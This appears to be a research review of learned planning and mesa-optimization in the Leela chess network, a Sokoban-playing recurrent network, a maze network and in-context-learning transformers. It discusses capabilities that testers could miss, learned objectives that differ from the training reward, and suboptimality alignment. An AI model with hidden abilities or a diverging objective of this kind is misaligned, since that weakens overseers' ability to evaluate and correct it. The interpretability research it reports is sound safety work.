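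So information about the future move still raises the probability of the right move. It is harder to show that this information put the right move on top. The team tested 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move led at the layer before last. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from the top in 29.9% of them, while cutting the strongest other connection in that head did so in 5.8%. Cutting both the L12H12 connection and a similar one in a second head raised the share to 44.4%. These shares are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. Still, the paper's conclusion that the model "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" has direct support only for a large minority of the puzzles tested this way, and the evidence is weaker for the full set of 8,648.

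In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head, the part of the network that predicts a win, draw or loss, rates the position after the right move above the position after Leela's chosen move. These ratings come from separate forward passes, with the move already on the board, so they don't settle whether the network acts on what its look-ahead finds. On the starting positions of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives an average win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% on solved puzzles. After the right move, the average for forgotten puzzles is 75.6%.

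A simple program that tried both moves and compared Leela's evaluations of the resulting positions would almost always pick the better move. Within a single forward pass, Leela either doesn't make this comparison or doesn't act on it, which is some evidence against step 2 in these positions. It would be wrong to conclude that Leela finds a win and then rejects it.

### A habit of playing safe

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still leads after the last layer's attention heads. It loses the lead in the layer's final step, a feed-forward step that processes each square separately.

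Sandmann and colleagues blame what they call "safety priors", which are learned habits of safe play that usually work well in chess, such as protecting one's own king, reducing the opponent's threats and avoiding sacrifices. The term is unrelated to AI safety.

To measure them, the team used Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016 whose hand-written evaluation scores separate features of a position, such as king safety and threats. For a feature c and a layer ℓ, they calculated

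$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_{m} \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

where s is the current position, $s_m$ is the position after move m, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer ℓ gives to that move. The result is the average change in the feature if one picked moves according to that layer. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that shelter the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

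This is only a correlation, so the team also tried to weaken the habit directly. Using positions from ordinary play, they calculated which direction in the network's activations would most increase the final output's preference for each feature. They then steered the network by pushing its activations along or against that direction. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at the layer before last. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. It also recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles, none of which were used to choose the setting. Random directions had much less effect.

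Another possible reason for this success is that puzzles reward aggression, so making almost any cautious player more aggressive would help, whether or not the player had worked out the solution. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to uncover.

The team tested whether steering merely makes Leela play more captures, checks and sacrifices. Features that track these types of move did steer somewhat better, but three of the four safety features worked clearly better than this relation predicts. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that steering at layer 2 recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the right move's log odds appeared only in the final layer. This suggests that the steering mostly weakened the late override and did little to help earlier layers find the answer.

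The evidence that cautious habits contribute to the override is fairly strong, but nobody has shown how the network implements them. Stockfish's features are only a stand-in for whatever Leela represents. Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks, but the team ran the patching and steering experiments on only one network.

### Is the training objective to blame?

Leela learned to match the results of tree search, not puzzle solutions. If the search had tended to avoid these sacrifices, Leela would be doing what training rewarded, and the flaw would be in the training objective.

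Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search, with its original settings, on every puzzle. Leela is trained to match the share of the search's visits that each move receives. On forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of cases. Leela's final output gives that move a median probability of 15.9%. The layer before last is closer to the training target than the final output is in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, by the error measure used in training.

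These positions most likely never came up in training, because gradient descent would have pushed the network towards the solution if they had. The team therefore describes the override as a failure of the network rather than of its objective. On solved puzzles, by contrast, the layer before last is closer to the target in only 7.3% of cases. Training likely produced a habit that helps in most positions and carries over to rare ones where it does harm.

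### What an overruled look-ahead implies about goals

In forgotten puzzles, Leela's look-ahead supports one move, but habits of safe play support another and determine what Leela plays. Step 4 therefore fails in these positions, at least where look-ahead really did produce the solution. If Leela optimized only for winning, it would play a forced mate that its look-ahead had found. Its behavior better fits a network with several learned influences on its moves, which usually agree, than one that chooses moves through one search aimed at one goal.

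The inference is not conclusive, because a player with a perfectly coherent goal might also decline a sacrifice it couldn't fully check. A failed sacrifice usually loses the game, and Leela's look-ahead may often be wrong, so caution could help it win more games. The value head gives an average 42.1% chance of a draw in forgotten puzzles, so a failed sacrifice would often throw away a possible draw.

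This defence doesn't work for the f1 puzzle. The value head gives Black a 96.0% chance of losing, so a player who cared only about the result would have almost nothing to lose by trying the queen capture. Leela retreats the queen anyway, which looks more like a habit it follows regardless of the stakes than a calculated trade-off.

The look-ahead that the experiments detected follows the winning line, and nobody has found a second one aimed at keeping the king safe, so the results don't suggest that Leela plans toward a rival goal of safety. But Hubinger and colleagues allow for imperfect optimizers, so Leela could still count as a weak one. The results also cover only one forward pass, and they can't show by themselves that search trained into a network's weights always lacks a coherent goal.

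A system built around the network can pursue a win much more consistently. When Sandmann and colleagues put Leela back into its normal engine, with MCTS, it played the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when each search was limited to eight positions, 92.0% with 128 positions, and 99.1% with 2,048. The hand-written search corrects the network's tendency because it tries the sacrifice and evaluates what follows.

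### Abilities that the moves don't show

The same findings are less reassuring about what a network can do. Judged by its moves alone, Leela seems unable to solve these puzzles, but one fixed change to its activations, or a brief search, brings out most of the solutions. Testers could miss an ability of this kind in a dangerous system, and a modest change to the system could then reveal it. Sandmann and colleagues similarly connect the findings to hidden capabilities in deployed models, which may surface when the inputs are unfamiliar or adversarial.

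Language models show something comparable. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that a correct answer can be readable at a model's intermediate layers even when its final answer is wrong. In most of the models tested, strengthening the internal support for the correct answer fixed most of these failures.

But an overseer can't simply trust the middle layers instead. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes language models whose late layers correct errors made in the middle layers, and weakening the late layers exposed those errors. Leela's last layer also helps more than it hurts, even on tactical puzzles. If Leela played the move ranked first at the second-to-last layer, it would solve about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but fail about 5,500 that it now solves.

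## What does a Sokoban-playing network plan, and how?

Leela learned to match the results of a tree search, so its look-ahead might partly be a compressed copy of a procedure that people wrote. The Sokoban network had no search to copy and learned only from rewards. Its internal state is also laid out like the board, which makes a plan much easier to find. Researchers have traced in some detail how this network builds a plan, and they can alter the plan so that the agent follows the new version.

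### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there permanently, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. This makes the game a popular test of planning. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge.

The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and loses 1 for pushing it off. It gains 10 points for finishing the level and loses 0.1 points for each step, so the best strategy is to solve the level quickly.

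*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A DRC is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one move to the next, whereas Leela's policy network starts afresh on every position. Each layer's state contains 32 grids, called channels, with one number for every square of the level. Small tables of weights, called kernels, update each number using the numbers on that square and its neighbours. Most of the experiments use DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. It has about 1.3 million parameters, a little over 1% as many as the Leela network that Jenner's team studied.

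The network learned through model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries moves and training makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than expected. It had no built-in program for predicting the effects of its moves or searching through them. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A rival design with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84%.

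### Buying time to think

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time to compute. To test the effect of extra time, they held the agent still at the start of a level while the network kept running on the same picture. The agent then solved considerably more levels.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) at FAR.AI and found that six thinking steps raised its solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points, to 81.3%. The gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Thinking time helped most on levels with long solutions and those where placing the first box too soon blocks the rest. On the latter, the agent without thinking time tended to push its first box onto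 a target about four steps too early.

The agent also seems to make time to think. It often walks in a circle before doing anything useful, although each step carries a penalty of 0.1 points. If circling gives the network time to compute, extra thinking time without a penalty should make it unnecessary. *Pacing Outside the Box* reports that thinking steps at the start of a level removed 75% of the cycles that began in the first five steps. In the middle of a level, 82% of cycles disappeared when the agent instead got as many thinking steps as the cycle was long. The 2024 paper also reports that the network's internal plan changes 60% faster during cycles than at other times. When the team retrained the agent with a "stand still" action that had a smaller penalty, it stood still for more of its cycle steps, but the total number of cycle steps stayed the same.

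These results show that the network benefits from more computation, but not that it uses the extra computation to plan. A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box* asked whether the extra time might just let the network extract more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network would. Answering this requires looking at what changes inside the network while the agent waits.

### Arrows on the board

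Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another DRC(3,3) and looked for two pieces of information about every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a position only after watching the agent play the rest of the level.

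Each of their probes had only 160 parameters and used the 32 numbers that a single layer stores for a single square. These probes predicted the agent's future far better than similar probes that used only the board. Letting a probe also use the neighbouring squares hardly improved its predictions, so the network seems to store information about a square's future at that square. In the FAR.AI network, a similar probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

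When the probes' output is drawn on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly join into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from tick to tick. Some grow forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several can grow at once until they meet. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. It suits Sokoban because every level has obvious starting points at both ends.

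The routes also change when they have a problem. In one level, the arrows at first take a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. But the box would block the corridor, cutting the agent off from the side it must push from next and from another box it needs. Over the next few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route. In other levels, two boxes initially head for the same target until one of them gets a different route. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network planned a way around it.

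Those examples were hand-picked. For a more systematic test, Bush and colleagues built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another box and target at its entrance. Pushing the near box straight onto the near target earns a point but seals the corridor. A search that works backward from the far end would need more time to reach this conflict in a longer corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14.

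A network that only extracted more complex features might show the same pattern, because its kernels also pass information only one square at a time. But while this network waits, the arrows show a route growing backward along the corridor. Once the route reaches the entrance, the arrow for the near box changes from a push onto the target to a push out of the way. This fits planning much better than a general improvement in how the network processes the board.

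### Making the agent take the long way round

To check that the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plan. For each possible value k, a probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$. Adding this list to the network's state g at square (x, y) should make the network represent that value there:

$$g'_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route, and the agent normally takes the short one. In half of the levels, the routes were for the agent to walk to the boxes, and in the other half they were for pushing a box. The researchers used probes to mark squares along the short route as "never" and to add an arrow pointing into the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test using probes with random weights.

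| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely between probes. In some levels, disturbing the short route with almost any numbers may be enough to stop the agent from taking it. But the trained probes did much better, especially in the third layer. The researchers supplied only the start of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest.

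In ordinary levels, the plan for the boxes matters more than the plan for the agent. The FAR.AI team tested this in 2024 by changing single planned decisions in the hardest set of levels. When they changed a box's planned direction, the agent followed the new direction 49.3% of the time on average. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left a box stuck. The corresponding figures for the agent's own direction were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

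Bush and colleagues' finding looks like the opposite of this because their levels separated walking from pushing. Once an agent is pushing a box, the box's route determines its movements, so changing the plan for those movements makes little difference, whereas an agent still walking towards the boxes isn't constrained in this way.

The agent doesn't blindly follow an altered plan either. In an almost empty level, the FAR.AI researchers imposed a winding route for a box during the first four steps, and the agent followed it. As soon as they stopped interfering, it switched to a simpler route with fewer turns.

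### Two routes for one box

Probes can show that a plan exists and that it matters, but not how the network makes it. In a later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the FAR.AI network's three layers and found that most have a recognisable meaning. A box-down channel, for example, has a strong value on each square from which the agent will push a box down. They call such channels "path channels". Twenty track box movements, 10 track the agent, and 29 combine several directions.

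One level has a single box, with a target below it and to its right. The network can push the box down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are equally good, so it has to choose between them.

The network starts its routes using kernels that respond directly to the picture of the board. These kernels activate a few squares leading away from the box, in both the box-down and box-right channels, and squares leading towards the target. Traces of both routes are therefore visible by the second of the three ticks before the first move, and "down" and "right" are about equally strong on the box's own square.

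Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen each route. If the box-down channel is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the square below, because that is where the push would take the box. A backward kernel does the reverse, starting from the target. Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route bend. They are weaker than the straight-ahead kernels, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

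On their own, the extension kernels would carry a route past the target or into a wall. Signals from targets and obstacles prevent this by adding negative values on those squares. Together, the kernels and these signals encode where a push moves a box and which pushes are impossible, so they amount to part of a model of the game, which nobody programmed into the network.

**Choosing one route.** The box can leave its square in only one direction at a time. When two short-term path channels are active on the same square, they suppress each other in a winner-takes-all mechanism, where a small advantage for one quickly grows until the other fades. Here the routes are equally good, but the box-down channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the box-right channels, so "down" wins on the box's square before the second move. The extension kernels then spread the result along the route. In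 an experiment, removing the connections between the box-down and box-right channels left both routes active.

Once the network has a route for a box, it must convert that route into a move for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so one kernel copies the box's route into an agent channel, shifted one square up. The agent channels also extend routes from the agent to the box. A few other channels pick out the move planned for the agent's current square, and the network's final layers convert this into an action.

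If two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions at different times, winner-takes-all competition would erase the plan for one of them. The network avoids this by having separate short-term and long-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps and the 40 after that. The plan for the later push stays in a long-term channel, where the competition doesn't affect it, and moves to a short-term channel once the earlier push is over.

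### Backing out of a dead end

Neither route in that small level is blocked, so the network never has to abandon one. Taufeeque and colleagues used a 20 × 20 level to study what happens when it does. In that level, a route growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it could continue straight or turn. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so the route continues straight, then bends around a corner and runs into a wall.

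The wall square gets a strong negative value. The same kernels that extended the route pass this value back along it, square by square, and weaken the plan at the junction. The weakened plan no longer suppresses the alternative direction there, so a new route grows along it and meets the one coming from the box. Programmers call this backtracking. An ordinary program would keep a list of the choices it has made and return to the latest one, but the network has no such list.

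The researchers tested this explanation by forcing the values on the wall squares to be positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the intervention in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had weakened sharply next to a negative square. Making that square positive preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as the competition between directions. The explanation is therefore well supported for moves further ahead but incomplete for imminent ones.

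### How much of the play depends on the plan?

One experiment tested how much the network relies on its path channels. It erased what certain channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. This removes any long-term plan in those channels but keeps whatever the network can work out immediately. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the experiment also included random sets of 37 path channels, for which the reduction was 41.3%.

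The researchers then edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, only slightly better than the 82.5% achieved with the earlier probe. Editing the agent channels worked in 53.2%. Editing the channels that hold the next move worked in more than 98%, but this is weak evidence about planning because those channels come just before the output. The bigger advance is that researchers can now read the plan directly from the network and examine the weights that produce it.

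Taufeeque and colleagues also trained four more networks from different random starting points. An automatic method found short-term and long-term path channels in all of them, in similar numbers, and the extension kernels looked alike. The winner-takes-all pattern was clear in most of them. These similarities make it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run. However, the researchers compared only labels and weights and did not repeat the ablations, and the automatic method is imperfect even on the network they had labelled by hand.

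The planning mechanism appears early. The main network had the winner-takes-all pattern after 19 million of its 2 billion training steps. Bush and colleagues saved copies of their own network throughout its first 50 million steps and found that the agent benefited more from extra thinking time when probes could detect its plan more clearly.

### Plans on a much larger board

A real planning procedure should work on levels larger than those in training. The network's final layers accept only 10 × 10 boards, so the FAR.AI team replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move from the recurrent layers. In 2024, one adapted network solved 59 of 480 levels larger than the training size in both dimensions. That share is modest, but these levels also often have more than four boxes.

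The later paper gives one reason for the failures. On a 40 × 40 version of the dead-end level, the plan fades after 10 to 15 squares, probably because training never required longer routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the plan by a constant, the plan reached further and the network solved the level without new training.

The paper's main text gives the scaling constant as 1.4, but in the appendix, which describes the experiment in more detail, the successful value is 1.2. The appendix reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while the values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. So 1.2 is probably the right figure, and the method works only within a narrow range. Still, the researchers used their account of the mechanism to predict which weights to change, and scaling other sets of weights worked less well.

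### Stronger evidence than in chess

The evidence for step 1, that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, is much stronger for the Sokoban network than for Leela. The chess evidence comes from a few percent of tactical puzzles and extends a few moves ahead. In Sokoban, the plan is visible in ordinary levels and covers dozens of steps. Bush and colleagues also did a kind of experiment that is missing for Leela. When they insert part of a different route into the plan, the agent completes that route and follows it.

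The evidence for step 2, that the network compares alternatives, has also improved, though it took longer to find. In 2024, the FAR.AI team concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best, because they had found no sign of a value for each plan and the benefit of thinking time didn't track how much work A*, a standard search program, needed on the same levels. In the later paper, researchers found two routes side by side and the connections that make them compete. The routes compete inside the plan itself, not just in the final move probabilities as they might in Leela, and the researchers could switch this competition off.

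On each square, the network compares directions by how strongly each is active. Nobody has found a place where it scores each complete plan. The strength of a direction still reflects the rest of its route, because a dead end further along weakens it. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these strengths as a learned measure of value, which is part of their case for calling the network a mesa-optimizer.

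On step 4, the plan largely governs what the agent does. Nobody has found a counterpart to Leela's forgotten puzzles. When the Sokoban agent blocks a corridor, the usual reason seems to be that it moved before its plan reached the far end. The plan is not the only influence, since the agent resists instructions to push a box where it would get stuck, and the channels outside the plan also contribute to its success.

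These findings all come from a network whose design suits Sokoban unusually well, because its memory has one cell for each square and its kernels act on neighbouring squares, just as pushes do. There is some evidence of plans in a more conventional network without recurrence, and preliminary evidence of plans in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

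### What nobody can explain yet

Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no clear meaning. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The known mechanism doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch. Small changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can change which route it picks, and the new route is sometimes worse.

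Bush and colleagues also found that when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network adopted the shortcut in some levels and ignored it in others. They suspect that it treats some routes as finished and stops looking for better ones. The network also plans routes for boxes in levels with no agent to push them. In some of these levels it later drops the whole plan, and they can't explain why.

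In one of the FAR.AI team's test levels, the agent can reach a single box by two equally good paths, one on each side. It takes three steps along the right-hand path, then walks back to the start and goes left. A planner that compared the complete paths before moving would have no reason to do this.

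## Are these networks mesa-optimizers?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from their Sokoban network that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist", and they consider the question settled. Jenner was more reserved about his team's chess results, which he called scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety" in personal reflections on the paper.

The gap is partly due to the evidence, which is stronger for Sokoban, and partly to the researchers meaning different things by "mesa-optimizer". Taufeeque and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and their slides define it as an AI that optimizes a goal and was produced by an optimizer. Neither definition requires the network to represent its objective explicitly. The definition by Hubinger and colleagues does, and Jenner's doubts about Leela concern that requirement.

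### An objective that someone could replace

Jenner was fairly convinced from the start that a network as strong as Leela had to do something like search, and he still strongly suspects that it sometimes compares several lines. But he never expected to find a compact objective, meaning a self-contained representation of what the search is for, so the safety case for the project mattered less to him than one might think. By his rough estimate, about 10% of his motivation was to get a real example of learned search to study, and another 10% was to find out whether learned search arises naturally.

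Leela's full engine shows what a compact objective looks like. MCTS tries out moves and uses the network's value head to score the positions they lead to. An engineer could replace that score with, for example, one that is high whenever both queens are still on the board. MCTS would then look for moves that keep the queens on, although the network's move suggestions would guide it less well. This is retargetable search, meaning the search procedure still works when its objective changes. The full engine isn't a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote its search.

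A search that a network learns in training might not keep its objective separate from its search procedure. It could consist of many chess-specific judgments about which lines to follow and when a line looks promising, without representing winning anywhere. Leela does have a value head that predicts wins, but nobody has shown that the network chooses its move within a forward pass by comparing those predictions. Jenner's team did not look for retargetable search in Leela, and Jenner thinks it quite unlikely to exist there.

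He cares about this because most safety arguments about learned search assume a compact objective, separate from the search procedure. A general search procedure could pursue a wrong objective as competently as the right one, like the maze agent that navigates skilfully to red objects. But if a network had a separate "goal slot", developers could also find it, read the objective and replace it with a better one. Both the risk and the remedy apply much less to a search made of chess-specific habits.

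### A value without the step penalty

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the Sokoban network has a component for each thing any search algorithm must do: represent states, predict what each action leads to, decide which options to explore next, and choose a plan by some measure of value. The measure of value matters most to whether the network is a mesa-optimizer, because an objective would have to enter through it.

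The researchers compare the activations in the path channels to a Q function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The activation on a square similarly reflects what lies further along the route and helps decide between conflicting directions. In their slides, they more cautiously call this "sort of a value function".

A real Q function for Sokoban would give lower values to longer routes, because every step subtracts 0.1 points from the score. But Taufeeque and colleagues report that the path channels' activations do not capture the length of a plan at all.

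The agent nevertheless tends to take short routes because the kernels can extend a route by only a few squares per tick, and short routes usually connect the box to the target first. Once a route connects, its activation grows stronger and the winner-takes-all mechanism deletes the unfinished alternatives.

If this explanation is right, the network should keep a long route over a shorter one when the long route gets a head start. One test used a level with one box and two paths to the target, 13 squares on the left and 7 on the right. The network's initial state was edited to contain both paths, each missing its last two squares. Both paths reached the target, but the left one had higher activation there because of the kernels that extend routes in a straight line. The network kept the longer path and deleted the shorter one. When the left path was missing three squares and the right path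 two, the network kept the shorter path.

One missing square changed the outcome, even though the winning path was six squares longer in total. This is good evidence about how the network chooses, but it comes from a single level and from a state the researchers wrote by hand. If both paths started from nothing, the shorter one would normally connect well before the longer one. Still, a head start of this kind may explain why Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes ignored a newly opened shortcut.

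### Different objective or different method?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that, at least in this level, the network values a valid plan that is close to completion rather than a short one. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between a system's mesa-objective and its behavioural objective, which is the one an observer would infer from what the system does. An observer of ordinary levels would infer that the agent's objective is to finish in few steps, but the objective one can read from the path channels is only to connect boxes to targets.

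One could also describe the same facts without mentioning a second objective. Breadth-first search, a standard way to solve mazes, explores every route of one step, then every route of two steps, and so on, and stops at the first route that reaches the goal. It doesn't penalize length, yet it always finds a shortest route because it explores shorter routes first. If someone tampered with its memory so that a long route was almost finished, it would return the long route. Most programmers would call that a corrupted run and wouldn't conclude that the program had a different goal.

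These descriptions imply the same behavior for the current network but different behavior for a faster version. If activation could cross the whole board in one tick, all routes would connect at the same time, and speed would no longer favor the short ones. A network that scored routes by length would still choose well, but the Sokoban network probably wouldn't, because its preference for short routes depends on activation spreading slowly.

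Hubinger and colleagues call a related case suboptimality alignment, where a mesa-optimizer has the wrong objective but behaves well in training because of a limitation in how it optimizes. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans the room only because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, and it would stop if it learned that this was false. The Sokoban network fits this description loosely, because its objective doesn't depend on length, whereas the robot's objective conflicts with cleaning.

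This indifference explains why Taufeeque and colleagues can call the difference benign. Six extra squares add about 0.6 points in penalties, before counting any extra walking, while finishing a level earns 10. The agent still pushes the box to the target, as the designers wanted. The result supports step 5 only in part, because it shows that the value guiding a learned planner can differ from the training reward, but not that the difference matters.

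The network may well keep track of length somewhere else. Like Leela, it has a value head, and this one learned to predict future reward, including the step penalties. Taufeeque and colleagues think it likely does so by counting the active squares in the path channels. The value head helps with training but does not choose the agent's moves. If they are right, the network contains a fair estimate of the reward it was trained on but doesn't use that estimate to plan routes. Someone looking inside a network for its objective could find the value head first and make the serious mistake of assuming that it guides the planning.

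### A simpler case, and a comparison

Before the Sokoban work, a researcher at FAR.AI had tried to find a mesa-optimizer in a simpler network. This network received a picture of a maze with two marked squares and had to paint the path between them white and everything else black. It learned from 9 × 9 mazes, and the researcher then ran it on a 33 × 33 maze. The network was recurrent, and training scored its output after a random number of iterations, which rewarded methods that reach an answer quickly.

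The mazes contained no loops, so there was only ever one path between the two squares. The researcher watched the output change over 40 iterations and inferred the following method:

- The network gives negative values to dead ends and positive values to the two marked squares, and these values spread along the corridors.
- At a junction, the spreading stops until values have arrived from all but one of the corridors.
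- If all of those values are negative, the junction becomes negative too. If any is positive, the junction becomes positive.

In the end, only the path between the marked squares is positive. People have long used this method, called dead-end filling, to solve mazes.

The researcher judged that the network is technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points, but that its range of goals is too limited to teach us much about more capable mesa-optimizers. Calling it an optimizer at all seems generous, because there is only one possible path and the network never has to rank alternatives. The account of its method also comes from looking at pictures of its output, without the interventions that support the Sokoban findings.

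| | Leela | Sokoban network | Maze network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compares alternatives | Partly: it develops several lines, but nobody has found a separate comparison | Yes: routes for a box compete square by square | No ranking: it rules out dead ends until one path remains |
| Represents an objective | None found | Partly: activations resemble the values of moves | Only as two marked squares in the input |
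| Objective can be replaced | Untested; Jenner thinks it unlikely | Untested | Accepts any two endpoints; otherwise untested |
| Objective differs from training | Untested | Yes, slightly: it leaves out the step penalty | Untested |
| Works outside its domain | No: it handles only chess positions | Untested beyond larger levels | Untested beyond a larger maze |

The Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer by the looser definition that Taufeeque and colleagues use, because it generates routes, compares them and acts on the result. It is a plausible candidate by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the case is weakest on the objective, because no part of the network seems to score finished plans. The goal of getting boxes onto targets may instead be spread across the mechanisms that build the routes. Leela doesn't qualify on the present evidence, mainly because nobody has found an objective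 in it.

Researchers could test the third row by writing the internal signal for a target onto an empty square and checking whether the network plans a route there and pushes a box to it. Moving a target on the board wouldn't be enough, since that only gives the network a new level to solve with the same objective. A more ambitious experiment would try to make the network keep boxes away from targets while its planning continued to work. Success would suggest that the objective and the search are at least partly separate. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the plan and the strength of the kernels, but they don't report changing the goal.

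### An optimizer with no aims in the world

Some networks come closer to having an explicit objective, though not a worrying one. Language models can learn from examples in their input without changing their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. One hypothesis is that they do this by running an optimization procedure during the forward pass. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues tested this in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), using small transformers that predicted the next item in artificial sequences.

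In the simplest task, each item $s_t$ is a list of numbers, and a hidden matrix turns each item into the next one, with some noise. Every sequence has a new random matrix, so memorizing one would be useless. The network has to work out the rule from the items it has seen so far. A good way to do this is to find the matrix Φ that minimizes

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

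This is the total squared error Φ would have made predicting each earlier item from the one before it. Applying the best Φ to the current item then predicts the next one.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on this objective. When they trained such a layer only to predict the next item, it learned almost exactly this step. Larger transformers, including standard ones, performed about as well as a procedure that takes one such step per layer. The researchers had tuned that procedure to predict well, not to imitate the networks, which makes the match more convincing. Probes also predicted the next item more accurately from later layers, as expected if the network improves its estimate layer by layer.

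It is unclear how far this extends. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer network learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition. It also finds that, in general, the trained network will not perform plain gradient descent on this problem. Von Oswald and colleagues call their system a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and say that more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

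Critics have disputed whether even the toy model is a mesa-optimizer. The transformers seem to compute one fixed formula, which happens to be the gradient of the squared error. If so, they can't be redirected to minimize the absolute error instead, as a program that computes the gradient of any function it is given could be. The critics argue that if this is enough to count as optimizing, the label applies to every program, since for any program one can invent a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does.

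This objection effectively makes retargetability part of the definition, and it is hard to say how much retargetability a network would need to qualify. One network might switch between three kinds of error depending on its input, while another might have a single parameter that changes which error it minimizes. At some point, changing the objective requires replacing so much of the circuit that the result is a new optimizer, but there may be no sharp line between this and redirecting the old one.

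Other critics accept that the network optimizes but deny that this is worrying. On this view, the transformer searches for a matrix that fits some numbers. It doesn't choose its outputs by predicting their effects, so nothing would lead it to acquire resources or resist changes to its parameters. Most functions are safe to optimize, and the danger comes from optimizers that evaluate consequences in the real world.

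That seems right about the danger, but it is a poor reason to change the definition of an optimizer. If only power-seeking planners counted, gradient descent would not be an optimizer, since it doesn't plan to affect the world either. The result also weakens the argument that training won't produce an internal optimizer because learning one is too inefficient. It is little evidence of whether training would produce one whose objective concerns its effects on the world.

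Taufeeque and colleagues similarly say that in-context regression isn't agentic behaviour, which is why they present their own network as the first clear case of an agentic mesa-optimizer. The network does evaluate consequences, in that its plans depend on where each push would leave a box. But these consequences are all confined to a small grid, so the network goes only a little way towards step 6.

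### How strict should the definition be?

Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it would be hard to tell whether a given network is a mesa-optimizer, partly because there was no general and precise definition of an optimizer. Later that year, Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that their definition excludes the best-known example of mesa-optimizers, humans produced by evolution, because most human decisions don't involve an explicit search. In Barnett's view, the brain usually considers three or four options at most, after habits and intuitions have ruled out most of the others, and there is little reason to think it compares those options against an explicit objective.

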